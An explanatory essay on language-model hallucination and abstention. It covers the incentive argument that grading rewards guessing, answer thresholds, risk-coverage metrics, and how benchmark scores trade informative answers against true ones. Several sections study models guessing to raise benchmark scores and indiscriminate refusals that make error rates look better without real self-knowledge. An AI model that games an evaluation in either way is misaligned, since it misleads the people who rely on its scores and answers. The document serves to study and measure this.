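# Does rewarding language models for saying "I don't know" improve their self-knowledge, or do they only answer less?

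## What does the incentive explanation of hallucination claim, and what would test it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Hallucinations appear in biographies, legal citations and medical references, but they are easiest to study in answers to short factual questions, because anyone who has the right answer can check them.

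In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The model could have replied "I don't know". That would have been an abstention, which is a reply that gives no specific answer. Many papers call this a refusal, but they don't mean turning down a harmful request.

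Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 birthday questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and abstains on 20. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. Its accuracy is 50% and its error rate is 30%, both as shares of all 100 questions. Its risk, the share of its 80 answers that are wrong, is 37.5%. Risk is a separate measure because the error rate falls whenever a model answers less, however it picks the questions to skip. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers the error rate without improving any of the model's decisions about when to answer.

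To skip only the questions it would get wrong, a model needs self-knowledge. Here that means information inside the model that distinguishes those questions from the ones it would answer correctly, and it doesn't imply awareness. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates are an example. A model that had learned the birthday would presumably repeat it, so the differing dates suggest that DeepSeek-V3 had not. Much of the dispute is about whether the model uses such information.

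### Where the errors come from

According to the incentive explanation, models hallucinate largely because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang made this argument in the September 2025 preprint and revised it for *Nature* in April 2026. Only the second half of the argument is about incentives.

The earlier half concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. One might expect a model that reads only true sentences to write only true sentences. Kalai and colleagues prove that it generally will not, by tying the writing of true sentences to an easier task, that of sorting sentences into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do the sorting: count a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number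 of plausible but false sentences. Now test this sorter on a mixture, half of it real training text and half of it falsehoods drawn evenly from the whole set. The result is

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid sentences and δ measures miscalibration, explained below.

The proof considers the sorter's two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting a false sentence. The model gives such a sentence a probability above 1/|E|, but the sentence has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the sorting test, so each of these mistakes adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to the sorter's error rate. The second is rejecting a true sentence because the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below this cut-off as the training text has there, and δ is the difference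 between the two totals. True sentences can account for only a little of the model's total, since they are few and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on false sentences.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound allows this because δ is close to 1 for such a model, as *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) shows in its notes on a lecture by Kalai. Pretraining does not produce models like that, because a large δ means that a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would predict the text better. The bound therefore constrains only models that predict text well.

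No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can't infer a birthday it never saw in training. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The number of facts seen once matters because it estimates how many were never seen, a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The 20% figure is for a simplified setting in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and it is subject to small correction terms. Vempala (2025) calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint.

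After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training. Vempala sees no reason in principle why this stage could not eliminate hallucination. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would not hallucinate.

### Why grading keeps them

The second half of the argument explains why post-training has not eliminated hallucination. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Under this grading, guessing a birthday scores better on average than abstaining, even though the guess has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that flags its uncertainty and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure.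 Model B gets the higher score. Real models show a similar pattern. In figures from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks that feature on influential leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its instructions to graders suggest that "I don't know" could score below an answer of fair quality that contains factual errors.

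It is a nearly trivial theorem that guessing maximises a score of this kind. The further claim that these scores led today's models to guess depends on how companies work. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version, argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly to improve benchmark results. This is plausible, and three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, so they have seen it from the inside. But they do not measure the effect, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

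### The answer threshold

If the trouble is that a wrong answer costs nothing, the obvious remedy is to charge for it. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. Give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

and abstaining scores 0. Answering pays when *p* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

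*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The answer threshold is the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and every guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, it is one half. Several training experiments use this second scheme, called a ternary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

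The same incentive can take the form of a bonus for abstaining. Give 1 for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong one. Answering now has an expected score of *p*, abstaining has *t*, and answering pays when *p* > *t*. The two schemes agree when *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), or, solved the other way, when

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

To see that they are one scheme on two scales, subtract *t* from each score in the bonus version and divide by 1 − *t*. The scores 1, *t* and 0 become 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), and the best choice is the same as before. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

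Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for wrong answers, and they tried this on four commercial models. They hope a model will answer when its chance of being right is above whatever threshold the instructions set, and abstain otherwise. In their preprint, they call this behavioural calibration.

All of this assumes that *p* differs from question to question and that the model has some access to it. A model that is right 60% of the time and has a confidence of 0.6 on every question will answer everything at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain on everything at 0.75. No penalty can make it abstain on the questions it would get wrong and still answer the rest.

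### The rival explanation

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses an imaginary model to separate calibration from discrimination. The model is perfectly calibrated, since its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but it has no discrimination, since its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias conjecture that real models have too little discrimination to abstain well, so removing their errors would also mean losing a great many correct answers.

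The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a confidence score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% (of all questions, judging by the arithmetic) meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still around 28%. It becomes negligible only at about 0.95, which no published method reaches on questions that depend on stored knowledge.

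OpenAI's partial answer is that recognizing its limits can be easier for a model than getting facts right. A small model that has learned no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, and calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. The Māori example is convincing but easy, because the whole subject lies outside what the model has learned. Recognizing the limits of its knowledge is harder when a model has half learned someone's birthday. Calibration is also the wrong property to appeal to, because a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is calibrated if 60% of its answers are right, even though its confidence doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

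The rival explanation also has a weakness. One of the reviewed studies found an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, which is far from perfect but well above chance. A model with that score has self-knowledge it could act on, so if it still answers every question, something other than ignorance must explain why. Yona and colleagues also acknowledge the opposing view that models hold more information about truth than current methods extract, in which case better probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) would find it. They doubt this for rare facts but don't claim to have ruled it out.

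So both explanations are probably partly true. The proof about pretraining is compatible with a model knowing what it doesn't know, even though it resembles the rival explanation in deriving errors from an inability to tell true sentences from false ones. For example, a model that can't pick out someone's birthday among 365 dates may spread its probability thinly over all of them, and it could use that spread to decide to abstain.

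### Four ways for errors to fall

Suppose a model answers every one of 100 questions, 40 correctly and 60 wrongly, and new training then reduces the wrong answers to 30. Each row below shows one way this could happen, using invented figures.

| Cause of the fall | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate refusing | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Acting on self-knowledge already present | 35 | 30 | 35 | 46% |
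| Gaining new self-knowledge | 35 | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| Answering more questions correctly | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

It would be accurate to report for every row that errors have halved. The model that refuses indiscriminately has learned only to answer less often, and it loses right answers in the same proportion as wrong ones. The two middle rows are deliberately identical. They differ only in whether the model already contained the information that picks out those 35 questions before training. If it did, the training taught it to act on that information; if not, the training added the information. Nobody can tell which happened from the trained model's answers alone.

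Abstention training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that makes "I don't know" a target or rewarded reply. It usually rewards right answers too, so a model may simply get better at answering the questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore count this gain separately from the quality of the refusals. The table also includes the bottom row for this reason, although that row is unrelated to abstaining.

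The two explanations predict different results when a developer starts to reward abstention. If the incentive explanation is right, the model already had usable self-knowledge, but the old grading didn't reward the model for acting on it. Its refusals should then fall mostly on questions it would have got wrong, few right answers should disappear, and its measured self-knowledge should be about the same before and after training. In the example, 30 of the 35 refusals (86%) replace wrong answers. Random refusals would replace wrong answers about 60% of the time, because 60% of the model's original answers were wrong.

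The pure form of the rival explanation predicts a result close to that 60%, unless the training adds information, in which case measured self-knowledge should rise. The milder version that Yona, Geva and Matias defend predicts that the model will pick out its wrong answers better than chance but still withhold many right ones. A rise in correct answers would not favor either explanation.

A model can therefore improve its self-knowledge and answer less at the same time. Even a model that abstains perfectly answers less, and it may rely entirely on self-knowledge it had before training. In that case, the reward has changed its behaviour without teaching it anything about itself. Real training runs can also mix all four causes, for example by correcting a few wrong answers while adding both appropriate and unnecessary refusals, so the useful question is how much each cause contributes.

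Comparing existing models cannot establish whether bad incentives cause hallucination. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and his co-authors name both missing capability and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. In Naboulsi's own experiments, asking for citations sharply increased the number of invented ones in post-trained models, but not in most base models. This would be expected if post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, but Naboulsi concedes that simple obedience to the request would explain the result equally well. Proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. Abstention training does this, but if a model stops guessing under a new reward, that shows only that incentives can change the behaviour, not that the old incentives produced it.

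## How can well-chosen refusals be told apart from fewer answers?

The baseline for any claim about refusals is random withholding, or dropping answers by chance. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a model with 40 right and 60 wrong answers halved its errors by refusing half the questions at random, but its risk stayed at 60%.

Write *c* for coverage and *r* for risk. Then

error rate = *c* × *r*

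and random withholding lowers *c* while leaving *r* alone. A model whose error rate has fallen may have done no more than this. To show that it chose its refusals well, an experimenter has to show that the risk fell too, and that the fall didn't come from better answers.

### The risk-coverage curve

Engineers faced this problem in character-recognition machines long before language models existed. Chow (1957) designed a recognition system that could reject a character instead of guessing, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 he derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of the best possible system. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the version of the problem in which errors and rejections each carry a penalty and the system minimises the expected penalty. The answer threshold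 in the incentive argument follows the same logic. Chow's rule relies on probability estimates, and according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), it no longer gives the best trade-off once those estimates contain errors.

The penalties for wrong answers and refusals are also hard to set. For example, it is hard to say how much worse a wrong turn by an autopilot is than an unnecessary handover to the driver. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) avoids this problem by studying risk and coverage directly. Its classifier has one part that gives an answer and another that decides whether to release it. At one extreme, the classifier releases every answer and accepts whatever risk results. At the other, it must never be wrong, which it can trivially achieve by rejecting everything. Between these extremes,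 each problem has a boundary separating the combinations of risk and coverage that some method can reach from those that no method can.

To draw a risk-coverage curve, researchers have a model answer every question and give each answer a confidence score. They then withhold the answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and record the risk each time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for networks that classify images. One of their networks was right on 93.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, so its risk at full coverage was about 6.5%. The risk fell to 4.9% when the network answered 96% of the test images, to 1.5% at 85% coverage, and to 0.9% at 79%.

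Only the cut-off changed; the network, its answers and the scores that ranked them stayed the same. Moving along a single curve therefore changes how often the network answers, but not its self-knowledge. Withholding answers at random would have kept the risk at 6.5%, so the falling curve is evidence that the network's scores already contained information about its mistakes before anyone raised the cut-off.

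A lower curve is a real improvement, and it can happen in two ways. One is better selection of which answers to keep. On ImageNet, a larger set of images, Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked the same network's answers by two confidence scores. The simpler score was the network's highest output value. The other came from running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its output varied. At 60% coverage, the risk was 10% with the simpler score and more than 20% with the other. Since the answers were identical, the difference came entirely from the ranking. The curve therefore measures a model together with a confidence estimator, and a poor estimator can make the model seem to have less self-knowledge than it does.

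The other way to lower the curve is to get more answers right. A model that learns more facts makes fewer mistakes when it answers every question, and its risk can also fall at every lower coverage, even if its confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Summarizing a curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all coverages:

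AURC = ∫₀¹ *r*(*c*) d*c*

A lower AURC is better. It summarizes fairly well how useful a model and its confidence estimator are together, but it measures self-knowledge poorly because it depends on how accurate the answers are as well as how well the confidence scores rank them. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Its risk is zero up to a coverage of 40% and then climbs to 60%, for an average of about 23%. A second model answers 80% correctly but has random confidence scores. Its risk is 20% at every coverage, so its AURC is better than that of the model with the perfect ranking.

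AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half, so it doesn't depend on how many answers are right. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Because only the order of the confidences matters, halving them all would worsen the calibration but leave the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

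Zhang and colleagues found many cases in which training a model purely for accuracy improved its AURC but worsened its AUROC.

AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, but a model in use operates at a single coverage, the share of questions it answers. Two estimators with equal AUROC can differ at that coverage if one is better at identifying the most doubtful answers and the other at identifying the safest. AUROC also requires a score and a candidate answer for every question, and a model that has learned to say "I don't know" gives neither when it abstains.

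### Matched coverage

The same difficulty arose at a conference on machine reading that *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) analysed for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some participants submitted a confidence for each character, and one such file was enough to draw a whole curve of error rate against rejection rate. Others submitted only a decision to accept or reject each character, which gives a single point. A language model after abstention training also gives a single point, because it answers some questions and declines others with no adjustable cut-off.

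A model with one fixed set of answers and refusals can still be compared with a model that ranks its answers by confidence, if both are measured at the first model's coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes fixing the highest acceptable risk and maximising coverage from fixing the lowest acceptable coverage and minimising risk. Comparison at matched coverage uses the second approach, so neither model can look better merely by answering fewer questions. If the trained model answers 620 of 1,000 questions, Zhang and colleagues take the 620 most confident answers of the comparison model, choosing at random among any that tie at the cut-off, and compute the risk of both sets.

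The most informative comparison is with the same model before abstention training. That model answers every question, and a separate confidence estimator withholds its least confident answers until both models answer the same share of questions. If these refusals prevent as many wrong answers as the trained model's do, the original model already had enough information to refuse that well, and training may only have taught it to use that information. If they prevent fewer, training may have added information, or the estimator may have missed information that was already there. Closing the gap with a stronger estimator would show that the original model had enough information, but failing to close it would leave both explanations possible.

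### Splitting risk into two abilities

Even when two models answer the same share of questions, a lower error rate on those answers could come from either better choices about which questions to refuse or more accurate answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing the model's response to each question before and after training.

Before any abstention, each of *N* questions has a right or a wrong answer. Afterwards, each has a right answer, a wrong answer or none. Three of the possible moves change the number of wrong answers directly. A wrong answer may become right, which removes an error. A right answer may become wrong, which adds one. And a refusal may take the place of a wrong answer, which also removes one. So

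wrong after = wrong before − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld

Refusals that replace right answers don't appear in this line because they leave the number of errors unchanged. But each one still uses up an allowed refusal without removing an error.

At coverage *c* the model answers *cN* questions and declines (1 − *c*)*N*. Dividing the line above by *cN* turns the left side into risk:

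*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − answering ability − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × distinguishing ability

Here *r*₀, the risk before any abstention, is the number of wrong answers before training divided by *N*. Answering ability is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by *cN*. Distinguishing ability, the share of refusals that replace wrong answers, is the number of wrong answers withheld divided by (1 − *c*)*N*.

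The first term, *r*₀/*c*, is what the risk would be if all the original mistakes remained among fewer answers. It can exceed 100%, as in the example below, so it isn't a risk that any model could have. For methods that start from the same model and end at the same coverage, *r*₀/*c* and (1 − *c*)/*c* are fixed, so any difference in risk must come from the two abilities. When selection happens outside the model, the answers never change and answering ability is zero. Geist and Wilkinson had already given the formula for this simpler case in reading machines, where the risk is all the errors minus the rejected errors, divided by the share of characters accepted.

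In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model at first gave 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and afterwards it refused 50 questions. The starting risk *r*₀ is 0.6 and the coverage *c* is 0.5, so *r*₀/*c* is 1.2 and (1 − *c*)/*c* is 1.

| What changes | Right | Wrong | Answering ability | Distinguishing ability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 refusals at random | 20 | 30 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
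| 45 of the 50 refusals replace wrong answers | 35 | 15 | 0 | 90% | 30% |
| The same 45, and five remaining wrong answers become right | 40 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| All 50 refusals replace wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 20% |

In the third row, the calculation is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. The model in the bottom row reaches the same risk by perfect selection, without improving its answers. Both models end with 40 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 50 refusals, so no score computed from those totals can distinguish them. To tell them apart, we have to compare each one with the starting model, question by question.

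Random refusals have a distinguishing ability of 60% here, and in general chance level is *r*₀. Rearranging the formula makes this visible:

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀ − answering ability − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × (distinguishing ability − *r*₀)

Refusals reduce risk only to the extent that the model chooses them better than chance. In the third row of the table, risk falls by 40 percentage points, 30 because the model chooses its refusals better than chance and 10 because it answers better.

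The share of withheld answers that were wrong means little without the model's error rate when it answers everything. When the CIFAR-10 network withheld about 21% of its answers, only about 27% of those were wrong. But just 6.5% of all its answers were wrong, so its refusals caught mistakes about four times as often as random refusals would have. If 80% of a language model's answers are wrong, 82% of its refusals can be justified even though it has almost no self-knowledge, because random refusals would be justified 80% of the time.

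Distinguishing ability also tends to fall as a model refuses more. In 23 of the 26 digit-reading systems that Geist and Wilkinson examined, the chance that the next rejected digit was a mistake shrank roughly in proportion to the number of mistakes left. The mistakes that were easiest to catch were rejected early. Arithmetic also limits distinguishing ability. If a model declines 80 of the 100 questions but would have answered only 60 wrongly, at most 60 of its refusals can replace wrong answers, so its distinguishing ability is at most 75%. This is another reason to compare methods only at the same coverage.

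### Where the counts can mislead

Because a trained model gives only one point on the curve, the comparison holds only at that coverage. Two curves may cross, so a method that does better when answering half the questions may do worse when answering nine tenths. Zhang and colleagues recover part of the missing curve by fitting a confidence estimator to the questions a trained model answers and withholding the answers with the lowest estimated confidence. This can only lower coverage further, because it can't recover answers the model never gave.

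The starting model is also an unreliable reference point because training can change which questions a model answers correctly. Studies of abstention commonly call a question "known" if the model answered it correctly before training and "unknown" if it didn't. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) sorts its results this way, but its table has no cell for unknown questions that the trained model answers correctly. One of the paper's models, Llama3-8B-Instruct, was right on 48.8% of the test questions in Pararel, a set of questions about factual relations, before training. After training on other questions from the same set, with a reward that partly depended on right answers, it was right on 59.4%. At least 10.6% of the test questions must have moved from wrong to right, which is about a fifth of those labelled unknown. On TriviaQA, a set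 of general-knowledge questions not used in training, the same model's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 61.7%. Practice on one kind of question probably helped the model use facts it already had. If so, some questions were wrongly labelled unknown.

An and Xu acknowledge that their measures require knowing what the model knew beforehand. The decomposition does better, because it counts corrected answers as gains in answering ability instead of leaving them out. But it can misjudge refusals when training changes what the model knows. If the model got a birthday wrong before training, learns the date during training, and then declines the question anyway, the formula counts this as a good refusal because it replaced a wrong answer, although the trained model would have been right. If the model has instead forgotten a date it used to get right, the formula can count a good refusal as a bad one. In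 both cases the trained model gave no answer that could be checked.

Chance also adds noise, because Zhang and colleagues judge the starting model by a single answer to each question. If the model gets a question right on half its attempts, which of the two categories it falls into for that question is more or less random.

Making the starting model look worse than it is also makes the later refusals look better. One team in the 1992 conference did this deliberately. For 90% of the characters that its system rejected to reach its second point, the system had originally answered with an illegal character, which was certain to count as a mistake. This made the rejections look unusually efficient, and Geist and Wilkinson noticed only because they examined the answers themselves. The same distortion can happen unintentionally with language models. Untrained models sometimes break the required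 answer format or repeat themselves endlessly, and counting that output as wrong would inflate *r*₀. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing methods only on questions where every method gave usable output.

Grading errors can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers and checked 300 of its grades against human ones. The grader accepted only one reply it should have rejected, but it rejected 25 correct answers. Such strict grading helps avoid understating a method's risk. It helps less in estimating how well a model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, because refusing a question counts as a good choice if the grader would have wrongly rejected the model's correct answer.

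Comparisons between two different models are weaker still. A model that is right on 90% of questions and refuses at random has a risk of 10% at any coverage. The model in the second row of the table, with 45 well-placed refusals out of 50, has a risk of 30%. The first model has a lower risk because it knows more, even though it has no self-knowledge. AUROC doesn't fully solve this, since it depends on how the questions suit each model. If half of a test is in a language that one model never learned, that model can rank its answers well just by recognizing the language. Only experiments that start from one model and change the training can hold knowledge roughly constant, and even then researchers have to measure answering ability.

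High accuracy deserves particular suspicion when a model answers very few questions. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly, and the second 8%. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The first may have learned to answer one easy type of question, such as those about national capitals, and to decline everything else. This separates right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but it relies on knowledge about a topic, so it wouldn't help on a test made up entirely of birthdays, where the model would have to judge which of its own half-learned facts to trust.

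Low coverage also leaves few answers from which to estimate risk. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with 5% coverage gives 50 answers, so one extra mistake raises its measured risk by two percentage points. Geifman and El-Yaniv account for this with an upper bound on the true risk, which loosens as the number of answers falls. At 95% confidence, a model that makes no mistakes in 50 answers could still have a true risk of nearly 6%.

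## How do published scores trade informative answers against true ones?

Leaderboards seldom show how a model would have answered the questions it refused. They give one number per model, so their designers must decide how much a refusal is worth. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and a refusal scores *t*, as in the bonus version of the answer threshold. If *t* is 0, a refusal counts the same as an error, and the average score is accuracy. If *t* is 1, a refusal counts the same as a right answer, and the average is the share of questions on which the model avoided an error. Any score that gives fixed points for each outcome can be rescaled to this form, so it implies a value of *t* even if its designers don't state one.

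### Truthful but uninformative

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and they rated each reply separately for truthfulness and informativeness. A reply is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. A model that answers every question with "No comment" is therefore perfectly truthful.

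The best model tested in TruthfulQA, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging it to be truthful, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so 37% of its answers were true but uninformative. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. Changing the prompt significantly affected how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the prompts probably did little more than replace false answers with uninformative ones, or the reverse.

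Larger models were generally less truthful and more informative. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror" and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Scoring only for truth therefore ranks the smallest model above the largest.

### Why the F-score favors guessing

SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI with 4,326 short factual questions, combines informativeness and truth in one number. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, take the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. With *c* right answers, *i* wrong answers and *n* refusals, this gives

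F = 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

They warn that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. The incentive is in fact stronger than that. Turning a refusal into an attempt adds 1 to the denominator whether the attempt is right or wrong, and it adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. If *p* is the probability of being right, guessing pays whenever 2*p* exceeds F, or

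*p* > F/2.

Because F is at most 1, the threshold never rises above 50%, and it is much lower for weak models. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.6%, so a 5% chance would have been enough. The trade-off between answering and being right therefore varies by model, and it favors guessing most for the models that know least.

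Models with similar F-scores can also behave very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0% and GPT-4o scored 38.4%, but Claude declined 35% of the questions and got 36.1% wrong, while GPT-4o declined 1% and got 60.8% wrong. GPT-4o had 9.3 more right answers per 100 questions and 24.7 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, Claude scores higher when each wrong answer loses more than about 0.38 points.

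Adam Kalai pointed out the weakness to Wei and colleagues in July 2024, more than a year before his own paper on incentives appeared. Wei and colleagues suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each error instead, which is the scheme behind the answer threshold. They admit that the choice of penalty is "somewhat arbitrary", but it is at least explicit. With a penalty of 9, none of their eight models would have scored above zero, because even the best was right on only 47% of the questions it attempted.

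### Two measures from one benchmark

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, took up this suggestion with a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software to 36 models and told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Their grader also had a category for partly correct answers, here *m*. With *N* questions in total, the Omniscience Index is

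100 × (*c* − *i*)/*N*

which is accuracy minus error rate, in percentage points. A refusal is worth exactly halfway between a right answer and a wrong one, so *t* is one half. A model that refused every question would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36. No model came close to doing this, since even the most reluctant attempted 42% of the questions, but Jackson and colleagues say that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5.

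They also report a hallucination rate:

*i*/(*m* + *i* + *n*)

The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, including those it refused, so it differs from risk. It is described as the chance that a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, but it can improve without any self-knowledge. The model from the earlier example, with 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, has a hallucination rate of 100%. Refusing half the questions at random lowers the rate to 37.5% (30 wrong answers among the 80 questions it doesn't get right) and leaves its risk unchanged at 60%.

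The rate can also get worse when a model improves. A model with 30 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 60 refusals has a rate of 14%. If it learns the answers to 40 of the questions it used to refuse and makes no new mistakes, its rate rises to 33%, because the same 10 errors are now divided by the 30 questions it doesn't get right instead of 70.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, keeps both formulas but calls the index Net Score. It drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though the models themselves haven't changed. A different model leads on accuracy, on hallucination rate and on Net Score.

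Artificial Analysis uses yet another trade-off in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on the benchmark has a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that refuses every question gets 5 of these 15 points. A model that answers every question gets 10 points multiplied by its accuracy, and nothing for hallucination if none of its answers are partly correct. In that case, it scores lower than the model that refuses everything if it gets fewer than half the questions right.

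These counts also depend on how graders separate refusals from errors. SimpleQA's instructions count a wrong name as an error even if the model hedges it. AA-Omniscience's instructions count a reply as a refusal if the model says it doesn't know who proposed an idea and then suggests two people it could have been. SimpleQA also grades some vague numbers as not attempted, such as "around 100k" when the right answer is 120,000.

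### The same two models under each score

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong and refuses 10, while model B gets 30 right and 10 wrong and refuses 60.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 30% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 53% | 43% |
| Questions without a false answer | 60% | 90% |
| Error rate | 40% | 10% |
| Risk | 44% | 25% |
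| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 80% | 14% |
| Accuracy minus error rate | 10 | 20 |

Model A does better on accuracy and the F-score, and model B does better on every other measure. If each right answer earns one point and each error loses *L* points, A scores 50 − 40*L* and B scores 30 − 10*L*, so B scores higher when *L* is more than two thirds. The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of 1, which puts B ahead by 20 to 10. The penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggest would put A ahead by 30 to 25.

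A penalty of two thirds corresponds to an answer threshold of 40%. A gives 50 more answers than B, with 20 more right and 30 more wrong. The choice between the models depends on whether additional answers that are 40% right are worth having.

These scores don't show which model has better self-knowledge. Suppose A would get 50 right and 50 wrong if it had to answer everything. All ten of its refusals then replace wrong answers, so it has some self-knowledge. Suppose also that B would get 75 right and 25 wrong, and that it refuses 60 questions at random, which leaves the 30 right and 10 wrong answers in the table. B then has no self-knowledge, although it has a lower risk, a lower hallucination rate and a higher net score than A.

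Suppose instead that A would have got all ten of its refused questions right, and B would have got all 60 of its own wrong. Every number in the table would stay the same, but B would be an excellent judge of its own answers and A would do worse than chance. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs the withheld answers, or at least confidence scores that allow a comparison at matched coverage.

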